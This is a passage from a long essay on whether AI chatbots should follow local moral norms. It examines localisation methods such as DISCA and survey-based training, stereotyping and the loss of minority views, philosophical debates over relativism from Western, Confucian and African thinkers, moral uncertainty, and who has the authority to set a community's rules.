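| Paragraph about the country's values | 0.452 |
| Fixed change to the scores for each country | 0.439 |
| Changing the model's internal activity | 0.430 |
| Averaging runs with random parts of the model switched off | 0.403 |
| Averaging the answers of six simulated people | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

DISCA also reduced misalignment in the other six models the researchers tried. The reduction was 3% for the smallest of the seven models and between 10% and 24% for the rest.

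It is much less clear that DISCA made the models follow each country's morals, because the misalignment score rewards less extreme answers. Switching off random parts of Phi-4 uses no information about any country, yet it achieved almost half of DISCA's improvement, presumably by making the model's answers less extreme. On four of the seven models, simply making every answer less extreme beat DISCA, although the researchers had used the human answers to choose the size of the adjustment.

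They also gave DISCA survey data from a random other country instead of the right one. Misalignment rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 for one model and from 0.395 to 0.412 for another. The right country's data gave a better result in only 11 or 12 of the 20 countries.

The running average in the last step accounts for much of the gain. By the final dilemma, it contributes 93% of the score, and it combines earlier dilemmas on unrelated topics such as age, sex and pets. The model then gives nearly the same mild preference whatever the question, which avoids large errors but does little to follow anyone's norms. Removing the search in step 4, the part that depends most on disagreement, slightly improved the average result for all seven models. Dao-Sy and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these checks.

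### Training on local data

Training changes the model itself. It is usually the most expensive option because each community needs its own data and often its own training run. The communities whose norms differ most from the model's defaults tend to have the least data and money for training.

The data can be text written by members of the community. Sorensen and colleagues expect this to help because a model in its first stage of training learns to produce each answer about as often as it appears in the text. Developers can also use survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that compares a model's answers to a World Values Survey question with those of people from various backgrounds, then retrains the model on the groups it matches worst.

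Sorensen and colleagues warn that it is unclear how well training on survey answers carries over to new questions. A model might learn how many Indians think children must care for their parents and still give the daughter its usual advice. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes an experiment with an older model, mT5, in which extra training only slightly improved the match with human answers.

A developer can also train a model to present the range of answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with one small model. An earlier system had to combine the output of several models, each specialised in one community.

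Ordinary post-training can make a model's answers less like a community's. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models from 2024 or earlier with the public's answers to survey questions, before and after post-training. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese people's answers and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans'. Post-training had made Gemma concentrate on fewer answers than people in either country give, rather than simply making it more American.

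### Stereotypes

A localised model can misrepresent a community by exaggerating what is distinctive about it. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite research in which labels such as a person's politics changed models' moral decisions much more than they change people's. If the chatbot learns that the daughter is from India, it may treat her as devout and obedient, and warn her about her family's honour when she wanted to know how to pay for a carer.

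One possible cause is that models learn about many cultures from outsiders. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes research suggesting that much of models' information about other cultures comes from English text. This would fit Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that models did best on religion and gender roles, which foreigners are especially likely to write about.

Survey data can correct some stereotypes. The young American in DISCA, for example, is "morally conservative on contested issues", which few people would have guessed. But it can't correct stereotypes about topics the survey leaves out.

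### How a majority becomes everyone

A model can also describe a community's majority view correctly but leave out the other views. Suppose that 60 of 100 villagers think the daughter must stay, and 40 think she may go. The developer shows them two draft answers, one for each view, and trains the model to give the one that more villagers prefer. "Stay" wins by 60 to 40, and the model then gives that answer in all of its next 100 conversations, although nobody decided to exclude the minority.

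A common way of measuring success favors models that ignore minority views. If 60% of villagers say "stay" and 40% say "go", a model that always says "stay" will agree with a randomly picked villager 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the villagers do will agree only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead. By that measure, the first model is off by 40 percentage points and the second is exactly right.

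Profiles like Aarav's have the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a profile combines ten opinions, each held by 60% of the population. If the opinions were unrelated, only about 0.6% of people (0.6^10) would hold all ten. Real opinions tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but people who match the whole "typical" profile may still be rare.

Simulating several people helps only if they differ in ways that matter. DISCA's four simulated Americans differ in age, but their descriptions are the same on eight of the ten topics. The method also combines their views into a single score. In tests of two models, at least one of the four was worse off by DISCA's own internal measure in just over half of the dilemmas.

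A chatbot can include the minority's view by presenting the range of answers. It could tell the daughter that most people in the village would expect her to stay, that a large minority would not, and what each side would say. To do this accurately, it needs to know roughly how many villagers hold each view, and national surveys may be a poor guide. If she wants advice from a particular outlook, she can say which. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend that systems rely on a user's stated preferences when these are available, and never infer a person's values from their nationality.

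## Do moral differences between societies justify different rules?

Suppose a company manages to make its chatbot give one answer in the village where the daughter's parents live and another in the city where the job is. It still needs a reason to do so. A common one goes like this:

1. Societies disagree about morality.
2. No neutral standard settles the disagreement.
3. So a machine should follow the morality of the society it serves.

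This question raises a practical version of what philosophers call the argument from disagreement, which usually concludes that moral truth is relative to a society. James Rachels retells an example from Herodotus in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who cremated their dead, what it would take for them to eat their fathers' bodies. He also asked some Callatians, who ate their dead fathers, what it would take for them to burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified by the idea.

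The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because they describe how things are and the third is about what to do. The argument needs a further premise, such as "where no neutral standard settles a moral disagreement, machines should follow the local view". That premise is itself a moral claim, and the first two steps don't support it. Someone who thinks there is no neutral standard might instead conclude that nobody knows what is right, or that moral claims are never true, and neither conclusion gives a developer a reason to make a machine follow the villagers' view.

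Even relativism doesn't supply the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two versions. According to appraiser relativism, the more common version, we judge by our own standards, so a Californian developer would judge the daughter's choice by Californian standards. According to agent relativism, the standards are those of the person being judged. The daughter's standards would then determine what she should do, but the company's own standards would determine what the company should do, because in that case the company is the agent.

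### Three kinds of disagreement

People sometimes share a principle but apply it differently, either because their circumstances differ or because they disagree about the facts. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, points out that drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France, although both groups may be following the same principle, to drive on the side that law and custom require. He thinks the same may be true of different customs about politeness, property and family responsibility.

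Rachels gives a much grimmer example. Some Arctic peoples used to kill healthy newborns, especially girls. Food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and a mother could carry only one baby as the group moved. Families first looked for someone to adopt the baby. Rachels concludes that these people's values were not so different from ours. His argument is convincing about why families killed some infants, but less convincing about why they killed girls more often. Rachels explains that men did the hunting and often died young, so boys were more valuable to the community. Someone who thinks every child has an equal claim to life could reject that reasoning even when food was just as scarce.

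When only circumstances differ, a chatbot should give different advice without changing its principles. If the principle is "make sure your parents are cared for", it may tell one woman to stay near her parents because there is no other care nearby, and another to move away because there is a good nursing home down the road. To apply the principle, it needs to know what care is available, but it doesn't need to know the community's moral views.

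People who share a principle can also arrive at different rules because they disagree about the facts, as Turiel and his colleagues suspected in the case of the widow who eats fish. But if a chatbot shares a community's principle and doubts the factual belief behind a rule, it has no reason to think that breaking the rule is wrong. Mary's case is different, because the chatbot should certainly tell her to drive on the right.

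In other cases, people share values but give them different weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of one society that puts freedom of speech first and another that restricts the press for the good of the community. People in both societies may care about freedom and the community. The Indians and Americans who disagreed about stealing a train ticket for a friend's sake probably also shared values but weighed them differently.

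Finally, people may hold incompatible principles. Harman takes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt's research among the Hopi, a Native American people. Harman writes that typical middle-class Americans accept a strong demand not to cause animals needless suffering, while the typical Hopi Brandt described did not. Neither group seemed ignorant or confused, and neither accepted a deeper principle that would explain why the demand applied to Americans but not to Hopi. Such cases are hard to establish because a researcher has to rule out every hidden difference in belief and circumstance, and Harman claims only that this one seems plausible.

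Curry and his colleagues found that 60 societies approved of nearly all the same kinds of cooperation but ranked them differently. This suggests that societies more often weigh the same principles differently than hold incompatible ones, although people who approve of "helping relatives" in general can mean very different things by it.

### Harman: duties depend on what a person accepts

Harman argues for relativism from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think it through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. The second is that people can differ in even the most basic demands they accept without any of these failings. If both are true, two people can have different duties with no deeper duty that explains the difference.

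The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which Harman defends by comparing morality with law. He argues that a law can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it, but that someone who morally ought to do something must have a reason to do it. He thinks a person has such a reason only if sound reasoning from her own starting point could lead her to act on it.

Harman believes that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither irrational nor misinformed. So on his view, the moral demand not to kill does not apply to them. Many people will reject the first assumption because they are more confident that contract killers do wrong than they are of any theory about reasons.

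Harman's theory also gives little support to following a society's morality, because it ties duties to what each person accepts. On his view, if the daughter has thought it through and doesn't accept that she must care for her parents herself, she has no such duty, whatever the village thinks. Harman considers it a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they don't accept, so if a company followed his theory, its chatbot could not tell the contract killer that he ought to stop. The company would also have to ask about each user's own moral commitments.

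### Wong: several true moralities, within limits

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, defends a more moderate relativism. In the summary of *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he compares traditions that value relationships and community with those that value personal autonomy and rights, and concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

*Natural Moralities* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2007), Christopher Gowans's review of Wong's earlier book of that name, explains how Wong derives the limits on acceptable moralities from the purpose of morality. In his account, morality serves to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish. Since people are partly selfish, no morality can do this without some norm of returning good for good. People also need to be able to set priorities and act on them, an ability they develop largely through those who raise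 them, so every adequate morality must support relationships like those in a family. These requirements rule out some moralities but leave more than one. Among those that remain, the norms a group has accepted determine what is morally true for its members.

Wong thinks this explains why we sometimes disagree with someone but find their view so reasonable that we lose confidence that ours is better. Gowans doubts that many people feel this way, but argues that Wong doesn't need them to, because it is enough if the facts about human nature limit what a morality can be without determining all of it.

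A universalist can accept those facts and still reject relativism because, as Gowans notes, one true morality could require different things in different circumstances, or permit either of two options. The daughter is free to go if that morality permits either choice. But if Wong is right and her village has put family first, it may be true that she ought to stay.

Wong replies that groups have to settle such priorities because cooperation would break down if everyone chose separately. This argument works well for rules like which side of the road to drive on, but it is weaker for filial duty. A village can manage if a few daughters leave, though perhaps not if all of them do.

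Wong's view also makes it hard to say which society a machine serves. Gowans imagines Confucian families in the United States, who belong to a mostly individualist country and to a tradition that conflicts with it. He says Wong needs an account of what is true for people whose groups conflict, but hasn't developed one. The daughter has the same problem if she belongs to a village, a profession and a church.

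### What do the critics say?

Rachels's main objection is that the argument from disagreement is invalid, because its premises are about what people believe and its conclusion is about what is true. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody infers from this that the earth has no shape. Rachels adds that relativism could still be true, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion.

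A relativist can answer that we know how to show a flat-earther his mistake, but not how to show the daughter's neighbours theirs. But this answer relies on the second step of the argument, that no neutral standard exists, and disagreement alone can't establish that. Universalists think that most moral disputes involve factual or logical mistakes, prejudice or self-interest. Relativists think that some would survive if everyone were informed and reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unreasonable to expect conclusive proof from either side. The second step is therefore plausible for some disputes but unproven for morality as a whole.

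Rachels also objects to the consequences of the theory that a society's code determines what is right in that society. If it did, nobody could criticise another society's political prisons or describe the end of an unjust custom as progress. An Indian woman who wondered whether the caste system was just would only have to check whether it fitted her society's code. A chatbot built on this theory would have a similar defect. If a user asked whether a custom was right, the chatbot could only tell her whether her society accepted it.

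Relativists can partly answer this by saying that a society's deepest standards may condemn its current practices, as opponents of slavery in the United States argued at the time. But it isn't obvious that every reform can appeal to standards the society already accepts. Wong can also condemn any practice that falls outside his limits.

Rachels thinks that some rules, such as caring for the young, valuing honesty and forbidding murder, exist everywhere because no society could survive without them. This argument works well for how members of a society treat each other, but it doesn't lead to a rule that protects everyone, because a society can survive for centuries while killing or enslaving its neighbours. Wong's argument is similar in that it also starts from what people need to live together. The two men differ mainly over whether the choices those needs leave open have one right answer.

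In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams attacks the first step by criticising the idea of "culture" that relativists rely on. Anyone who says that two societies disagree must first decide what each one believes, and Haidt's interviews in Philadelphia showed how hard that can be even for one city. She also holds that even in the most serious moral disagreements, people share some background agreement that they can reason from. The daughter and her mother, for example, may both think that neglecting the old is wrong and that parents should want their children to do well.

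Moral agreement between societies can settle more when it is specific. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) examines a collection of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world and sees a growing consensus on fairness, transparency and other values. But Younas also notes that "fairness" may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, so societies that agree fairness matters may still disagree about which rules are fair.

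### Is "follow local morality" a universal rule?

"Always follow local morality" is a universal rule because it applies to every developer everywhere. It can require different conduct in different communities without contradiction, just as "Drive on the side that local law requires" applies to every driver but requires driving on the left in some countries and on the right in others.

The rule that AI systems should follow each community's moral rules has a problem only if its defenders support it by denying that any moral rule is universal. In that case, it isn't universal either, and a developer whose own society believes in spreading its values has no reason to obey it. The popular idea that relativism requires tolerance has the same problem. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some and false in others.

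Rachels suggests that a careful relativist would say each society's norms apply within its borders. On this view, the German soldiers who invaded Poland in 1939 were subject to Polish norms. This avoids the absurd result that an aggressive society's morality permits its invasions, but only by adding another universal rule, which the aggressors might reject. Borders are also a poor guide for a chatbot whose user lives in one country, worries about parents in a second and is talking to a company in a third.

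Harman considers a related objection to relativism as a whole, which is that if one person has a duty and another doesn't, some general moral principle must explain the difference. He replies that a general explanation need not be moral. The difference can be that it is rational for the first person, but not the second, to accept the moral demand. This may answer the objection to his account of duty, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to defer to her users' society, because a rational person could easily decline to.

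Supporters of localisation can instead argue for a universal moral rule. In the 1980s, Wong proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, this rule forbids a lot of interference, because a society that values the press less than we do might reasonably reject our justification. Wong now argues that every adequate morality includes accommodation, his term for coexisting peacefully with people we disagree with, learning from them and sometimes compromising. He thinks this is necessary because some serious disagreements will never go away.

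Both proposals are reasonable, but neither requires a machine to adopt local morality. A chatbot can avoid lecturing the villagers, explain their view fairly and treat them with respect without telling the daughter that they are right. Anyone who accepts one universal rule also has to explain why there are no others, such as a rule against helping people harm their neighbours.

Bernard Williams defended a "relativism of distance", which applies only to outlooks we could not really adopt. He thought it pointless to call a medieval samurai's way of life just or unjust, but he thought we could still judge outlooks we could adopt. The daughter could live by her parents' morality or her colleagues', so even on Williams's view she can sensibly ask which is better.

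### Confucian arguments about family

Sociocentric morality is common in certain places, but philosophers also argue for it, and many of them think their conclusions apply to everyone.

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, two modern interpreters of Confucius, use the term "role ethics" for the view that people are made up of their roles, such as daughter, neighbour and teacher, and live well by living these roles well. On this view, a person doesn't exist before her roles and then decide whether to take on the duties of a daughter. This is somewhat plausible, because people learn to speak, trust and care for others in relationships they didn't choose. But they may still be able to judge those relationships later, since they may have learned to judge there too.

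Mengzi, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, without any thought of a reward. He took this to show that everybody has the beginnings of virtue. He thought people develop these first by caring for their own parents and children, and then extend that care to other people's. His argument is about human beings in general, and no part of it applies only to China.

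A well-known passage in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, resembles the passenger's dilemma. A governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified that his father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is uprightness. A defender can say that people first learn loyalty and trust at home, so a state that rewards sons for informing on their fathers damages the relationships that teach people to be honest, though the sheep's owner might answer that he needs the truth now.

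The Chinese philosopher Mozi, who lived between Confucius and Mengzi, sharply criticized this partiality and argued that we should care for everyone impartially. Suppose a man is leaving on a dangerous journey and has to entrust his family to someone. Mozi says he would choose a person who cares for other people's families as much as their own. This is a good reason to want an impartial guardian. But the man wants one because he cares especially about his own family, and the example doesn't show that this is wrong. Mengzi thought that impartial care amounted to denying one's father. A developer who set out to give Chinese users "Chinese morality" would have to take sides in this dispute.

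Different traditions also sometimes reach the same verdict for different reasons. *The Polymathics of AI Ethics* (Venegas Obando, 2025) describes three reasons for returning a lost wallet. Kant would do it out of respect for the moral law, and Mengzi out of compassion for the owner and disdain for theft. For the *Daodejing*, a Daoist classic, a truly virtuous person returns it because keeping it never crosses her mind. Venegas Obando concludes that AI systems should draw on several traditions. Doing so may well improve how they explain their advice, but all three traditions support returning the wallet, so this example gives no reason for different rules.

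### African arguments about persons and community

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave an influential account of African communitarianism in his 1984 essay "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought". He argued that human beings become persons in the full sense over time, by taking part in community life and meeting their obligations, and that they can fail to do so. He pointed out that mourning is often much more elaborate for an old person than for a small child. On this view duties come before rights, and the daughter would become more of a person by caring for her parents, rather than giving up part of herself.

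Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied that Menkiti's account gives the community too much authority. He agreed that people are social by nature, but argued that they can also make moral judgments and choices, and can criticise the community that raised them. The Akan of Ghana may say that someone who behaves badly "is not a person". Gyekye took this as a criticism of the man's conduct, not a denial of his worth as a human being. Under Gyekye's "moderate communitarianism", people therefore have individual rights but should still give great weight to their duties. His reply is persuasive because Menkiti's account makes it hard to say what a community owes to someone it considers a failure.

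Thaddeus Metz, who has taught for many years in South Africa, has tried to turn *ubuntu* into a precise moral theory. *Ubuntu* is a word from the Bantu languages that Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* translates as "humanity". In Metz's theory, roughly, an action is wrong if it fails to respect people's capacity for relationships in which they both share a way of life with others and care about how others' lives go. In "Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa" (2011), he argues that this capacity gives human beings their dignity, and that serious violations of human rights degrade this capacity.

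Metz's theory counts strongly against the daughter abandoning her parents, but also against relatives keeping her at home with threats, because people who coerce each other don't share a way of life in the sense he values. A critic might object that the theory can't easily explain duties to people with whom no relationship is possible, such as someone in a permanent coma.

Metz offers this as a rival to utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, not as a report of what Africans believe. If he is right, a chatbot should give communal relationships as much weight in Chicago as in Johannesburg. A developer who followed Mengzi only for Chinese users would likewise be treating his argument as a local custom. These theories may be mistaken, but they are proposals for rules that apply to everyone, so a single code for all communities need not be individualistic.

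Moral differences between societies can also justify some local variation in rules without relativism. "Fulfil the duties of your roles" is one principle, but societies define the role of a daughter differently, so following it may require different things in different places, just as driving safely means keeping left in some countries and right in others. Unlike with driving, someone still has to ask whether people ought to fill a role at all, since slaves and their owners also had roles.

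### What if a developer doesn't know which morality is right?

Most developers will not settle these disputes before they release a product, but their uncertainty is not in itself a reason to follow the local morality in each place. Suppose a developer is 60% confident that the daughter may go and 40% confident that she must stay. Those figures are the same whether the daughter lives in the village or the city. Many thoughtful villagers believe that she must stay, which may be some evidence that they are right, but it would also be evidence about daughters in the city.

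Suppose that half of the users live in each place and that exactly one view is right for everyone. If the developer gives all users the answer she considers more likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that everybody gets good advice and a 40% chance that nobody does, so on average 60% of users get good advice. If she gives each place its own answer, exactly half of users get good advice. She might accept the lower average to avoid being wrong everywhere. But she could get the same protection by tossing a coin to choose each user's answer, so avoiding that risk isn't a reason to defer to anyone's society.

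The calculation changes if she thinks relativism may be true, because local advice would then be right for everyone and a single answer for only half. Call the probability of relativism *r*, and keep the 60–40 split for the rest. The two policies do equally well when:

*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*)

This gives *r* = 1/6, or about 17%, so a developer who thinks relativism is more likely than that has some reason to localise. If she were 90% confident in her preferred answer instead of 60%, the threshold would be 44%. The argument applies only to forms of relativism that make the local majority's view true for each user, and Harman's does not.

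The case for caution depends less on such guesses. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him trick his adult sister into handing over her passport, because the family has decided she must not go abroad. The chatbot's developer thinks there is a 70% chance that families have the authority to decide this. If they do, refusing means the family loses some convenience, say 1 unit, since they can still talk to her. If they don't, helping means the sister loses her freedom, say 10 units. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from refusing and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from helping. The developer would have to be about 91% sure of the family's authority before helping became the better choice. The calculation is the same in every country, so it supports one cautious rule for all of them.

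William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. A well-known difficulty is that it measures the harms recognised by different moralities on one scale. The man might say that his sister's departure would ruin the family's honour, and that refusing would do 20 units of harm, not 1. The developer can reject his figure, but only by relying on a moral judgment about how much honour matters. Caution is easier to defend when the possible harm is serious by almost any standard and hard to reverse.

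A cautious chatbot could help the daughter find out whether the employer would hold the job for six months, what a carer would cost and what her parents want. These steps are useful whichever morality is right. But caution is not perfectly neutral, because even a modest-sounding reply like "It's your decision" takes the individualistic side on whether her family should have a say. Caution also helps much less if her father has only weeks to live and the job starts on Monday.

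## Who may set a community's rules, and what about members who disagree?

Whether to localise an AI system is partly a question about who may decide, and that question would remain even if everyone agreed that one morality is correct. If a developer knew for certain that it is morally permissible for the daughter with the job offer to leave, the villagers could still ask what right a foreign company has to tell their children this. Similarly, a doctor who knows which treatment is best still may not operate on a patient who refuses it. People can also have authority and be wrong, since voters are entitled to elect the worse candidate.

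Who has the right to set an AI system's rules may depend on what the system is for. A village that runs its own school has a strong claim to decide how the school's AI tutor talks about family, just as it chooses the teachers. Its claim is weaker over what a chatbot tells a villager's daughter when she asks in private about her own life.

### The case for community control

Some groups have a claim to govern themselves. The philosopher Will Kymlicka developed the best-known theory of such claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) summarises. He gives the strongest rights to indigenous peoples and national minorities, because larger states absorbed them by force. In his view, immigrants chose to move, so the wider society owes them fair terms for joining it but not a government of their own. By this reasoning, the Sami in Norway would have a better claim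 to set the rules for AI systems in their schools than recent immigrants in Oslo.

Kymlicka also argues that a state can't be neutral between cultures, because it has to run its schools in some language. A company has a similar problem. Its chatbot has to answer the daughter somehow, and any default will suit some communities better than others.

Giving everyone the same chatbot may therefore be less fair than it sounds. Kymlicka (1998) describes a political parallel in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*. Ethnic Russians who settled in the Baltic republics defended their settlement by appealing to the right to move freely within the Soviet Union. Everybody had this right, but when enough Russians used it, the original inhabitants risked becoming a minority in their own homeland. The parallel is imperfect because settlers can outvote the locals, whereas people can ignore a chatbot.

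When people object to outside standards, Kymlicka warns, the trouble often lies in who is imposing them and on what terms. They may have no objection to individualism itself. For example, villagers might agree with everything a chatbot says about daughters and still resent that its rules came from a company they can't vote out.

Emmanuel Goffi, a philosopher of AI, makes a related complaint in a 2021 commentary on the website Beyond the Horizon. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, of which 53 (63%) came from the West. No African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. These figures are old, and they describe documents rather than the behaviour of AI systems. Chinese companies now make popular models too, but the ones Haslett's team tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, so models from more countries won't necessarily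 have more varied defaults.

Goffi adds that even in Western countries the debate is practically closed to the public. A user in Ohio may therefore have no more say over the moral rules a chatbot follows than a user in Lahore. This strengthens the case against letting a few companies decide, but it supports giving the public more control everywhere, which needn't mean different rules in different places.

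### Do AI suggestions make cultures more alike?

If billions of people consult systems with the same default, their ways of life may become more similar without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested a small part of this worry in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggested ways to complete their sentences as they typed.

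The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants could ignore the suggestions and accepted only about one in eight. Even so, the model generated about 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

The table shows the main results. Similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, compares numerical summaries of what the texts say. The classifier is a simple program that predicts whether a text's writer is Indian or American.

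| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian to American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier correct, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier correct, leave emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% (13 of 24) | 44% (16 of 36) |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 13.9% (5 of 36) |

The email result is the most striking. Of the people who had suggestions, 55% were Indian, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right almost as often as the classifier. The changes in whom and what people chose to write about are too small to mean much in samples of this size.

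Suggestions also made writing more similar within each group, but the similarity between Indians and Americans rose more. To measure each group's shift, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who had none. Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12, which are both small effects. The tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

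Some of the lost detail was cultural. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets and "family gatherings", which could describe festivals in many countries.

This does not show that the suggestions changed anyone's moral views. A person can describe Diwali blandly and be as sure as ever of what she owes her mother. The participants filled in a short questionnaire about their values, but the researchers used it to check that the Indians and Americans differed, not to measure any effect of the suggestions. Writing with a language model may affect opinions, since Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its views. But nobody has shown that a chatbot's default changes what people in a society think about family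 duty.

Community control might not prevent the loss of variety either. One participant who wrote without suggestions described making biryani in the style of Malabar, a region of south-west India. A model adjusted to "Indian" norms might suggest biryani instead of pizza but never mention Malabar, which would make Indians more like each other while keeping them different from Americans. Agarwal and colleagues propose, among other things, letting users upload samples of their writing, which would give control to individuals rather than their communities.

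### A patchwork of local norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, propose a way of organising community control. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Since disagreement is likely to last, they would have developers ask how people can live together, instead of looking for one set of human values to build into every system. They put forward four principles:

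- **Contextual grounding.** The system receives information about its surroundings, such as the region, people's social roles and local holidays.
- **Community customisation.** Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** The system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority, each with a defined role.

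One company could build a general model and keep basic safety limits in place while developers elsewhere adapt it to particular settings. The village school's tutor and a Berlin law firm's assistant could run on the same model but follow different norms. The company would still set the safety limits, so the proposal reduces the power of a few foreign firms without ending it.

The main argument for this arrangement is practical. Leibo and colleagues fear that a single standard would provoke resistance, weaken trust and destabilise institutions. They may well be right, but they report no test of this prediction. Differing rules could also cause resentment, for example if a woman learned that the same company's product gives her cousin abroad more freedom than it gives her.

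Leibo and colleagues anticipate the charge of relativism and reply that their view is pragmatism. Norms vary, but people can still study which ways of handling conflict work. This avoids the conclusion that any norm is acceptable, but it makes peaceful coexistence the main test, and an unjust arrangement can be peaceful. They themselves observe that order may rest on coercion or habit, and that people may only behave as if they agreed with the rules. For example, the daughters in a village may not object openly because they have learned that objecting is useless.

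Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people will converge on factual questions, because standards of evidence vary between cultures too. If developers took this to mean that a community may decide what its chatbot presents as fact, a widow in Bhubaneswar could never learn from the chatbot whether eating fish really affects her desires. She needs an honest answer to judge the rule for herself. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can settle some disputes, so their proposal is compatible with giving her that answer.

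A community's norms also affect people outside it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They think a society has to manage such conflicts through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what an AI system that takes the bakery's orders should tell the couple before any court has ruled. Telling the system to follow the community wouldn't resolve this, because the baker's community and the couple's would give it different instructions.

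### Who speaks for the community?

National governments are the obvious candidates to set a community's rules, because companies can easily identify them and governments can block a product. But a government that claims to defend its people's culture may be defending its own power, or the interests of the people it listens to.

In a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin says that several states, including India, Bangladesh, Jordan and Israel, entered reservations to the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, particularly to the article that gives husbands and wives the same rights in marriage and divorce. Most of the states that objected to this article cited religious law. Okin says that no country made such cultural reservations to the earlier convention on racial discrimination, and that cultural excuses are less likely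 to be accepted when the subject is whaling or rainforests. If she is right, appeals to culture succeed most often when women are the ones harmed, which is a good reason to ask whom a government consulted.

A defender of governments can reply that companies represent these women even less, and this argument is strong when the government is elected. If a company ignored India's parliament because parliament might not speak for Indian women, it would be substituting its own judgment for the women's as well as parliament's. However, a parliament's authority to make marriage law doesn't obviously include authority over what a chatbot says about whether that law is just, since citizens of a democracy are supposed to be able to discuss that question.

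Okin argues that, at a minimum, anyone who claims rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, and not only its elders or its men. For a chatbot, this could mean that the developer interviews the village's daughters in private before writing down the village's rules, and publishes how many people disagreed. This is slow and expensive, and the developer would still have to decide what to do about any disagreement. But without such consultation, the developer has little basis for calling the rules the village's own.

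### Members who disagree

A community's rules can harm some of its members. Okin describes a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage and five children. Under the community's divorce law, he owed her only a few months' support. India's Supreme Court ordered him to pay more, under a general law against leaving people destitute. Many Muslims were angry that a court of the Hindu majority had interpreted their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, by Okin's account, overturned the judgment. The protesters and the woman both had real grievances, but giving the community authority addressed only the protesters' grievance about who was judging them, not the woman's poverty.

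Kymlicka tries to separate the two issues by distinguishing "external protections" from "internal restrictions", as Palma reports in *The Subject of Minority Rights*. An external protection shields a group from outsiders' decisions, while an internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an external protection is Quebec's limits on the use of English, which are meant to protect French. Its example of an internal restriction is a rule of the Pueblo, a Native American people, that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. In his liberal theory, Kymlicka supports many external protections but is suspicious of internal restrictions.

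The distinction works well for some decisions about AI. If the villagers insist that a company offer its chatbot in their language and describe their customs accurately, they are protecting themselves from an outsider's neglect. If they insist that the chatbot not tell the daughter that many villagers think she is allowed to go, they are restricting a member. A local default is a protection if she can change it and a restriction if she can't.

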